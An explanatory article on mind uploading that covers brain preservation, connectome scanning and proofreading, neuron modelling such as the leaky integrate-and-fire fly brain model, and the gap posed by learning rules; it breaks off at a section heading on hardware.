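# Mind uploading: how a person might continue as a whole brain emulation

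## What it would mean to upload a person

Mind uploading is the proposal that a person could go on living as a computer model of their brain. In the version that researchers discuss most, technicians would preserve the brain, scan it finely enough to record how its cells connect, and build software that reproduces how that particular brain works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap for this, written after a workshop in Oxford, and researchers still measure their progress against it. Nobody has uploaded a person or even a mouse.

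An upload is an emulation of a particular person, and to upload someone is to make such an emulation. The person whose brain supplied the information is called the biological original. "Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech, for reasons that are easier to understand once you know roughly what a brain contains.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. Each one receives input through branching fibres called dendrites. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels down its output fibre, the axon. Axons end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ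 in strength. The brain's update rules describe how experience changes neurons and synapses, and a model without these rules could respond to input but could not learn.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others, and through which synapses. It falls well short of a full description of that system because it leaves out which receptors are at each synapse and which ion channels (the pores that shape a neuron's electrical behaviour) are in each cell. It also leaves out neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change the responses of many neurons at once.

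The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of total synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or very roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. The most precise count, for the neocortex alone, is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, so the bottom of the range is probably too low. The thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres across, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair.

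### Why memory might outlast a silent brain

Preserving a brain stops its neurons from firing. If memory and character existed only as ongoing neural activity, they would be lost before the scan began. Heart surgery provides the best evidence that they don't exist only in this form.

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool the patient to below 20 °C and stop the circulation, which is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, usually goes flat at around 16 to 20 °C, though *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that the temperature varies widely between patients. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues followed up 29 people in mentally demanding jobs whose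 circulation had stopped for 17 to 54 minutes. The patients, and someone who knew them well, rated changes since the operation on a five-point scale where 3 meant "not much change". The averages were 3.01 and 3.00, and the memory scores were also close to 3.

That result comes from a questionnaire, and 16 of the 45 people who received it never replied. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a comparison of cognitive scores from before and after surgery, which is less encouraging but supports the same conclusion. Eleven of 29 patients with circulatory arrest had new deficits, some of them in memory, as did 13 of 33 patients who had surgery without it. Heart surgery seems to impair some people's memory whether or not the brain's electrical activity stops.

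The brain may not go completely quiet when surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) reports usable EEG from only nine patients, three of whom still showed slow waves while their circulation was stopped. Even a flat trace from forehead electrodes doesn't prove that every neuron is silent. Deep anaesthesia is a milder example of the same thing, and patients routinely wake from it knowing who they are. It breaks the EEG into bursts separated by flat stretches, a pattern that *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns* also describes in people cooled below about 24 °C.

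McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, who advocate brain preservation, add two further cases in *Structural brain preservation* (2024). Some avalanche victims whose hearts stopped from cold have recovered with their memories and personalities. Vita-More and Barranco trained *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, then cooled the worms to a glass-like state and revived them, and the worms kept what they had learned. The worm result is more striking because the cooling stops molecular motion as well as spikes, but nobody has independently replicated it, as *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* acknowledges. McKenzie and colleagues also concede that short-term memory probably depends on ongoing activity. An upload made from a preserved brain would therefore likely lack memories of the person's last moments.

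So long-term memory seems to lie largely in lasting physical structure, but it is much less clear which structure. Candidates include the number and strength of synapses, the ion channels that set how excitable a neuron is, chemical changes to DNA, and the insulation around axons. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites a finding that in some neurons, dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit, vanish in the cold and grow back in the same places when rewarmed. Something must mark those places, and a scan that recorded only the spines might miss it.

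The same team surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Only 45.6 percent agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, molecules included; 32.1 percent disagreed. When asked what else would be needed, respondents most often chose recordings of brain activity. Response rates were low (7.3 percent in the larger of the two groups invited), and one member of the team works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Still, the gap between the two answers matters for uploading, because a fair number of neuroscientists apparently think that memory is in the synapses but doubt that a static snapshot of them would be enough to recover it.

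### Emulation and simulation

A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom made this distinction in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues kept it.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary model is a simulation, however good its prose, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

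Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes by a rule *f*, depending on its inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O* through a function *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if, given the same inputs and a nearly matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

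Requiring an upload to do exactly what the biological original would have done is too strict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what it would have done.

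A model can also qualify as an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements on features such as wiring, cell types, learning and neuromodulation. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranks more demanding criteria for success. At one level, the emulation shows the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species. At the next, its activity resembles one individual's brain more than any other brain, and it has most of that individual's memories and skills. The roadmap does not examine the three highest levels, which are filling the person's social role, having conscious experience, and being a true continuation of the person.

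### How much detail, and what has to be true

The descriptions so far depend on a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
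| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing properties and changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
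| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Further down the table, the computing power required rises steeply, while the things to model get simpler and better understood. In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The poll is nearly two decades old, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved the question of which biological details matter.

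The project depends on some such level existing. Engineers can predict what a computer will calculate without tracking its electrons, because the logic is insensitive to the small details of the current. Turbulent fluid offers no such shortcut. Sandberg and Bostrom call the favourable case scale separation, and they are frank that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it. Their other working assumptions are these:

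- Computability: a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or any part it can't calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: builders need to understand the components and their interactions, and can do without a theory of the whole brain.
- Component tractability: science can understand the smallest parts in the model well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could actually build can run the result.
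- Brain-centeredness: accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* treats physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, as convenient but not strictly necessary. An emulation with conscious experience would require multiple realizability, which means that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. A closely related view, functionalism, holds that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of, so a computer that reproduced the right organisation would also have a mind.

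### Three routes

The roadmap mostly describes scanning a preserved brain. Technicians would fix the tissue with chemicals, cut or expand it, image it, trace every neuron, estimate how each part behaves and run the resulting emulation. Scanning at the resolution needed to see synapses destroys the brain, so this is called destructive uploading. The physical assumption is that dead, fixed tissue still holds whatever made the person who they were. The computational assumption is that modellers can work out how a neuron behaves from how it looks and which molecules it contains, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. The assumption about the self is that someone can survive a complete stop and a restart in another medium. McKenzie and colleagues say that most philosophers and most of the public tie survival to memory, personality and other psychological traits. That view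 would support the assumption about the self, but many people who accept it are still reluctant to be scanned.

Gradual replacement would start with a living brain and transfer its functions bit by bit to artificial parts, with the person awake or recovering between steps, until the artificial parts performed all of them. The working brain would supply its own current state throughout, so nobody would have to rebuild a mind from a static image. This method rests on a much harder physical assumption, that devices can take over a neuron's electrical and chemical connections inside living tissue without damaging neighbouring cells. Each device must also change with experience as the neuron would have, or the person would slowly lose the ability to learn. Its appeal depends mostly on the assumption that someone whose life continues unbroken would remain the same person, whereas a copy made after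 death might not be that person.

In reconstruction from traces, developers would build a model of someone from their writings, recordings, messages and other data, without using the brain. This is the least physically demanding approach, but it relies most heavily on data, which would have to describe the person closely enough to predict their behaviour in situations the record doesn't cover. The diary example shows why Zanichelli and colleagues doubt this would work. By their definitions the model is a simulation, so anyone who counts it as survival has to hold that sufficiently similar behaviour is enough.

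### Where things stand in late 2026

No one has completed any of these routes. Language models can already imitate particular people from their writings, but that is simulation. Gradual replacement of a whole brain remains a thought experiment. On the scanning route, researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals, including the worm and the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues published their report, the largest densely reconstructed block of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample was about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recording neural activity is further behind. No experiment had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, and experiments in the worm had recorded about half.

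In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, described the existing models of the worm and fly brains as basic, said that mouse models covered only certain regions, and put human emulation a few decades off. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists four things any real emulation must have: the wiring, the relevant non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all four. Schons also expects the first human emulations to pool data from many brains, which would make them models of a generic human brain without any particular person's memories.

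## Preserving a brain and scanning it

Within minutes of the heart stopping, enzymes begin to break down neurons and the brain's smallest blood vessels begin to clog. The blockages are serious because those vessels are the only practical way to get preservative into every part of the brain. Whether a brain is worth scanning therefore depends heavily on the first 15 minutes after death.

### Fixing the brain before cooling it

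Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines two older techniques, chemical fixation and cryogenic storage. Aurelia Song, who runs the preservation company Nectome, developed it and published it with Greg Fahy in 2015. As Song (2026) explains in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, neuroscientists could already fix a brain almost instantly with aldehydes such as formaldehyde, but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century. Cryonicists, who store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep tissue cold indefinitely but damaged it while loading it with antifreeze. Fixing the tissue first let Song add the antifreeze slowly, without crushing the tissue.

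The version meant for people goes like this:

1. The patient receives a blood thinner and then takes a lethal drug under an assisted-dying law.
2. Once the patient is legally dead, a surgeon puts a tube into the heart and flushes out the blood.
3. Pumps send aldehydes through the blood vessels. The aldehydes bind neighbouring proteins together, which locks cells and their contents in place.
4. Over several hours, the team raises the concentration of cryoprotectant, the antifreeze that replaces water so that ice can't form.
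5. The team cools the body to about −32 °C and keeps it there.

The antifreeze, or cryoprotectant, was the hardest part to get right. Water passes out of the brain through the lining of its blood vessels faster than cryoprotectant passes in, so the brain shrinks. Song found that pumping for longer did not solve this by itself.

The method doesn't keep the brain alive in any ordinary sense. Fixed neurons can't fire, respond to signals or make new proteins, and nobody knows how to undo the fixation. João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist, in *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026), that the procedure preserves structure "without expectation of biological viability". This is a serious drawback for someone who hopes to wake up in their own body, but it matters much less to someone who wants to be uploaded, since the scan would destroy the tissue anyway.

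Cooling slows chemical change in a preserved brain. Brain banks often keep fixed brains in fluid at room or refrigerator temperature, and the tissue keeps its shape for decades, but *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* notes that antibodies gradually stop recognising its proteins. Nectome's team estimates that at around −35 °C key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 percent in 6,000 years, though this is a theoretical projection, as Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) points out. The direct evidence covers a much shorter time. Song kept half of a preserved rat brain in an oven at 60 °C overnight, which she equates to at least a week at room temperature, and under the electron microscope it looked nearly identical to the half kept cold.

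Ordinary cryonics organisations usually begin only after a natural death, sometimes hours or days later. They perfuse the brain with cryoprotectant alone and store it in liquid nitrogen. Robert Ettinger, an early champion of cryonics, thought that future "surgeon-machines" might repair even the damage from simple freezing, as Song recounts in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. In *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), she accepts that no physical process truly destroys information, but doubts that anyone could recover it from tissue so badly distorted.

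### The evidence from prize animals and pigs

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 to get better evidence than cryonics organisations were providing. The foundation offered a $100,000 prize for preserving a brain so that its wiring stayed traceable and would very likely last a century. Wiring is traceable if someone following images of the brain can connect each synapse to the neurons it belongs to.

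Hayworth watched Song preserve, vitrify (cool to a glassy state without ice) and rewarm a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He cut and imaged the samples himself, at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist known for mapping connectomes, then traced neurons through blocks taken at random from different regions and awarded Song the prize. Anyone can check part of the evidence in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

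Both animals were unconscious but alive when the pumps took over from their hearts, and the law does not permit starting the procedure on a living person. In *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, Song, LaVergne and Wróbel (2026) adapted the procedure to start after death. They used pigs, whose brains and circulation resemble those of humans, and copied the timing of a physician-assisted death. After fixing the brains and adding cryoprotectant, they examined samples with light microscopy and 3D electron microscopy. They concluded that the brains were traceable if the blood washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

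That limit is based on very few animals. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pig was preserved well after 13.8 minutes without circulation, and two were preserved badly after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. So 14 minutes is roughly the longest delay that worked. The true cut-off for pigs could be several minutes later, or it could differ from one pig to the next. Nectome uses a limit of twelve minutes, based on its experiments with rats.

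There may not be a sharp cut-off. Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid gets through a brain after its circulation has stopped. Within a single study, flow usually declined steadily as the delay grew. In one experiment on rabbits, the whole brain filled if the delay was under 5 minutes, but about half of it failed to fill after 15 minutes and about 60 percent after 30. Results varied far more between studies. After 15 minutes, experiments that used carbon particles as a tracer filled from about 5 to 90 percent of the brain, and the reviewers attributed most of that spread to differences in method.

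Some of these limits can also be eased. In one rabbit study, giving the sugar alcohol mannitol before a 15-minute interruption cut the unfilled area from 51 percent to 8 percent. Cooling the body beforehand also helps. The reviewers have an interest in the answer, since they all work for preservation organisations and one of them, Borys Wróbel, also co-wrote the pig study. If anything, though, their review weakens the pig study's headline number.

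I would worry more about where the samples came from, if the aim is a whole-brain scan.

New Scientist reports that the team took its samples from the cortex, the brain's outermost layer. Kalfus and colleagues report that in their own post-mortem pig study, the white matter, which carries the long-distance axons, was not fully preserved, especially in areas where the territories supplied by two arteries meet. A brain with a perfectly preserved cortex but damaged white matter would have lost many of the connections between its regions.

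No result in humans matches the one in pigs. Song says the best-preserved whole human brain she knows of belonged to a 46-year-old man with the motor neurone disease ALS, whose body she perfused about 90 minutes after an assisted death. The perfusion fluid never filled some regions, and Hayworth judged that even the well-filled tissue was not traceable. In March 2026 Nectome said it hoped to start preserving people that year, by appointment only.

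### A human brain stored without fixative

Another 2026 study examined a brain that cryonicists had preserved under much more typical conditions. It belonged to L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who died of cancer at 73. His oxygen supply was poor for the two days before legal death, and three hours then passed, with his brain cooled, before perfusion began. The team perfused it with M22, a cryoprotectant mixture, without any fixative, then took small pieces of cortex and stored them in liquid nitrogen for four years.

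Fahy and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, found no sign of ice damage when they rewarmed the pieces. Under the electron microscope, the cells and synapses were dehydrated but mostly intact, and partly diluting the M22 restored the neurons' normal shapes. This is better than many critics of cryonics would have predicted, given how long the brain had gone without a proper blood supply.

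It doesn't show that the wiring survived. M22 is about 100 times as concentrated as blood plasma, and it draws out so much water that a brain can lose half its weight. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary by an advocate of aldehyde fixation, points out that broken membranes would be hard to see in tissue this compressed. Fahy's team examined the rehydrated human samples only with light microscopes, which can't show whether the membranes are intact. They did use electron microscopes on partly rehydrated rabbit brains, and the tissue looked much better, but its wiring still wasn't clearly traceable. When they diluted the M22 further, some neurons burst. The team says it has solved this problem but has not yet published the data.

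The pig and Coles studies are hard to rank. The p 
igs' brain tissue was traceable, but it was preserved after a delay of only minutes, and few dying people could be preserved that quickly. The delay for Coles was realistic, but nobody knows whether his tissue is traceable. Preserving a brain without fixative also leaves open the possibility of restoring its function. In February 2025, another team recovered electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue, which would have been impossible if the tissue had been fixed.

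### Whether the structure still holds the memories

Even if a fixed brain is perfectly traceable, a sceptic can object that a dead structure need not contain memories. The heart-surgery patients described earlier kept their memories while their brains were electrically silent, but their neurons were alive and restarted on their own. The neurons in a fixed brain will not restart, so researchers would have to recover from the tissue everything that living cells would have supplied on waking.

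Song replies in *Less Dead* that fixation holds much more than the wiring in place. If a memory depends partly on the ion channels in a neuron or on chemical marks on its DNA, those molecules should still be there, because the aldehydes have immobilized almost every protein, lipid and nucleic acid. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks memory lies outside the synapses, but a weaker one to anyone who doubts that the molecules remain readable. Fahy and colleagues say that fixation limits studies that depend on "general molecular integrity". The prize judges tested for traceability, which concerns the shapes of cells and has little to do with their chemistry.

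A direct test would be to train an animal, fix its brain, and work out from the tissue alone what the animal had learned. The pig study didn't include such a test. In McKenzie's *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 334 US physicians gave a median 25.5 percent chance that ideal preservation keeps enough information.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

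Almost every existing connectome comes from electron microscopy. Technicians stain fixed tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin, and either slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick or shave the block away with an ion beam, taking a picture at each step. The best instruments resolve about 4 nanometres, which is more than enough to follow an axon 50 nanometres across, and the images show cell membranes clearly.

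However, electron micrographs show little of the brain's chemistry. It is hard to tell from them which neurotransmitter a synapse uses, and receptors and ion channels are largely invisible.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue to reveal its chemistry. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, anchor the molecules of interest to the gel, and add water to spread them apart. An ordinary light microscope blurs together points closer than roughly 300 nanometres. If the tissue swells 15-fold in each direction, points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 300 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best protocols reach a lateral resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the same sample.

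This is hard to do on a large scale. Expanding the tissue 15-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by more than 3,000, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about four cubic metres of gel. The gel must also swell evenly, because a distortion between neighbouring pieces would break the axons that cross from one to the next. Existing systems can image whole expanded mouse brains quickly, but at a lower resolution than tracing requires.

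### Tracing and proofreading

The microscope produces a stack of pictures, and software traces each neuron from one picture to the next. The software may mistakenly cut a neuron in two where the axon gets thin, or join two neurons that touch. One false join can give a model thousands of connections that the person never had. Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading, and in the largest human sample it took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron.

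At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year, so software has to do nearly all of it. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the newest AI methods had cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, bringing the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. They thought this made it affordable to fully reconstruct a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain, though they still listed proofreading as an important bottleneck.

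Molecular barcodes could reduce the work further. Each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, which the software uses to match fragments on either side of a gap. But living neurons have to make the proteins, so a person hoping to be uploaded would presumably need some kind of gene delivery throughout the brain before dying.

### What researchers have mapped

The largest finished map is of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers first released it in 2025, and the version published in September 2026 has about 166,700 neurons. Teams have also imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish, with around 100,000 neurons, several times, but as of late 2025 they were still proofreading it. The two big mammalian samples are much less complete:

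| Sample | Volume | Cells | Synapses found by software | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.054 mm³ | about 166,700 neurons | – | complete |
| Mouse visual cortex (the MICrONS project) | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 neurons | 523 million | a small fraction |
| Human temporal cortex | 1.05 mm³ | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells at first release |

The mouse map took seven years and covers about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. Current projects aim for 10 mm³, or 2 to 3 percent. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution, although a projection in a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong reads as if someone had.

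The human tissue came from an operation for epilepsy. The 0.00007 percent mentioned earlier comes from the text by Zanichelli and colleagues, but one of their tables has 0.000001 percent. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.4 million mm³, so 1.05 mm³ of tissue is between 0.00007 and 0.0001 percent of it. The figure in the text is therefore right for a large brain, while the one in the table is too small by a factor of at least 75, probably because someone wrote the fraction, about a millionth, and added a percent sign.

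### What a whole human brain would take

If a microscope takes 6.5 hours to image 0.001 mm³ of tissue at synaptic resolution, it would need 7.8 billion hours, or about 900,000 years, to image the 1.2 billion blocks of that size in a 1,200 cm³ brain. With optics 56 times faster, it would need about 16,000 years. A thousand of these faster microscopes running day and night could finish in 16 years, assuming the tissue was always ready to image. One of them would need between six and seven years to image a mouse brain of about 500 mm³.

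The need for fine resolution accounts for most of that time. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, already images 1 mm³ per minute, fast enough to scan a whole human brain in a little over two years. But its pixels are 300 nanometres across, too coarse to show individual synapses. Connectome researchers often assume three-dimensional pixels 10 nanometres across, and 27,000 of those would fit inside one of SYNAPSE's.

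Scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images, compared with about one exabyte (a thousandth of a zettabyte) for a mouse brain. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes for the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine facilities the size of semiconductor plants, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel.

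Mapping the connections between neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including everything from tissue preparation to proofreading. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Faster electron microscopes account for part of the drop. Software that traces neurons accounts for much of the rest, because it reduced human labour, which was the main expense.

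Even $100 per neuron is far too expensive for mapping a mammal's brain. At that price, a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and a human brain, with 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. Both figures are probably underestimates, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complex branches than those of a baby fish. To map one human brain for under $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

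## Turning the scan into a running brain and testing it

To turn a connectome into a running simulation, modellers must choose an equation for how each neuron responds to input and set a value for every parameter in it, including many that the microscope did not measure. They have made the most progress with the fruit fly.

### From a map to equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. Input pushes the neuron's voltage up, the voltage leaks away when the input stops, and if it gets high enough the neuron fires and starts again. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for all 127,400 neurons in their version of the fly connectome. Each neuron follows two equations:

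d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

- *v* is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, and *t* is time.
- *V* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), to which *v* returns without input.
- *g* is the combined push from spikes that have recently arrived, also in mV.
- *T* is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how sluggishly the voltage responds.
- *τ* is 5 ms and sets how quickly the push fades.

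When a spike arrives, *g* jumps by *w*, which is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two neurons. The jump is upward if the sending neuron is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 mV. *v* then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms, and the spike reaches the next neurons 1.8 ms after the neuron fires.

Say a spike reaches a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses, so that *w* is 27.5 mV, and a second spike comes the same way 3 ms later. In steps of 1 ms, which is coarser than a real simulation would use, the numbers go like this:

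| Time (ms) | *g* (mV) | *v* (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | first spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 41.6 | −48.8 | second spike arrives |
| 4 | 33.3 | −46.9 | |
| 5 | 26.6 | −45.5 | |
| 6 | 0 | −44.5, then −52.0 | the neuron fires and resets |

In the first step, *v* rises by 27.5/20, or about 1.4 mV, and *g* loses a fifth of its value. Alone, the first spike would have raised the voltage by a little over 4 mV, and that rise would then have faded. With these settings, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 162 or more synapses.

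Software predicted from electron micrographs which neurotransmitter each neuron uses, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The other numbers came from earlier fly research, except the 0.275 mV per synapse, which Shiu and colleagues tuned on one behaviour. They chose it so that MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, would fire at about 80 percent of its maximum when they drove the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second.

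The model works even though it leaves out so much, which is a little surprising. The wiring clearly contributes, because the sugar signal reached MN9 in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

### What more detailed neurons add

A leaky integrate-and-fire model adds up all of a neuron's input at a single point. In a real neuron, several inputs that land close together on one branch can set off a local spike that they wouldn't cause if they landed far apart. To capture this, modellers divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, and let current flow between neighbours. Each compartment usually gets its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the opening and closing of the ion channels that generate a spike.

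More detailed neuron models need more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Their five-compartment neuron needs about 3,450. Two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations, though some models have thousands. Nobody expects to run a brain by simulating individual atoms, because such simulations cover a few microseconds at best and an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

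### What the wiring leaves open

If two neurons each make 100 synapses onto a third, their spikes have equally strong effects on it in the fly model. In a living fly, one neuron's effect might be several times stronger because its synapses are larger or the receiving neuron has different receptors there. Researchers can infer some of these differences from structure, since the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in mouse cortex. But in the worm *C. elegans*, anatomy alone predicts rather poorly how activity spreads, which Shiu and colleagues attribute to chemical signals that bypass synapses.

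Recordings of a living brain only partly reveal how its neurons affect one another. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or some third neuron may drive both. Even when the wiring is known, many combinations of model settings will usually fit the same recordings. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can intervene, for instance with optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons light-sensitive channels so that a laser can switch them on or off. If B responds when the laser activates A, then A influences B. Researchers can do this systematically in a worm or a baby fish, but hardly across a human brain, so human emulation would depend on learning the link between structure and function in small animals and hoping that it carries over.

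Another way to fill in missing numbers is to train them. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted its 734 free parameters until it could detect motion. The simulated cells then behaved much like real ones in recordings the team hadn't used for training. However, the network represents a typical fly's visual system, not any individual's. It also lacks neuromodulation, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and electrical synapses, as Machine Learning for Science (2024) acknowledges.

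### Why learning is the largest gap

None of the models described so far changes with experience once it is running. BAAIWorm, the most advanced model of *C. elegans*, couples a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and can wriggle towards a target, but it doesn't change with experience either. Its connections are fixed, so it is at best a frozen emulation.

A frozen emulation of a person might function well for a minute. Activity already circulating in the network could sustain a thought for several seconds, so the emulation could perhaps follow a question and answer it. Soon afterwards, no trace of the exchange would remain. The emulation would be worse off than a patient with severe amnesia, who can usually still learn new skills.

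Fixing this would require update rules that work on several timescales. Synapses weaken or strengthen over fractions of a second as they are used, and modellers have decent equations for that. Over minutes to hours, a synapse tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken if the order is reversed. Simple versions of this rule fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones, with the help of gene expression, sleep and hormones. The equations for these slow changes are the poorest.

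Researchers can follow a synapse for a week in a living brain, but they can measure it at full resolution only after the brain is dead. So they can compare one animal's synapses with another's, but they can't scan the same brain at full resolution both before and after it learns something.

Mistakes in the update rules would also be hard to spot. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, leave people able to talk but impair their memory of what happened, so a fairly modest chemical change can disrupt learning while much else still works. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start as a good likeness of the person and then drift. Fortunately, the rules probably vary much less between people than the wiring does, so researchers might need to work out most of them only once.

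### The hardware for one human brain

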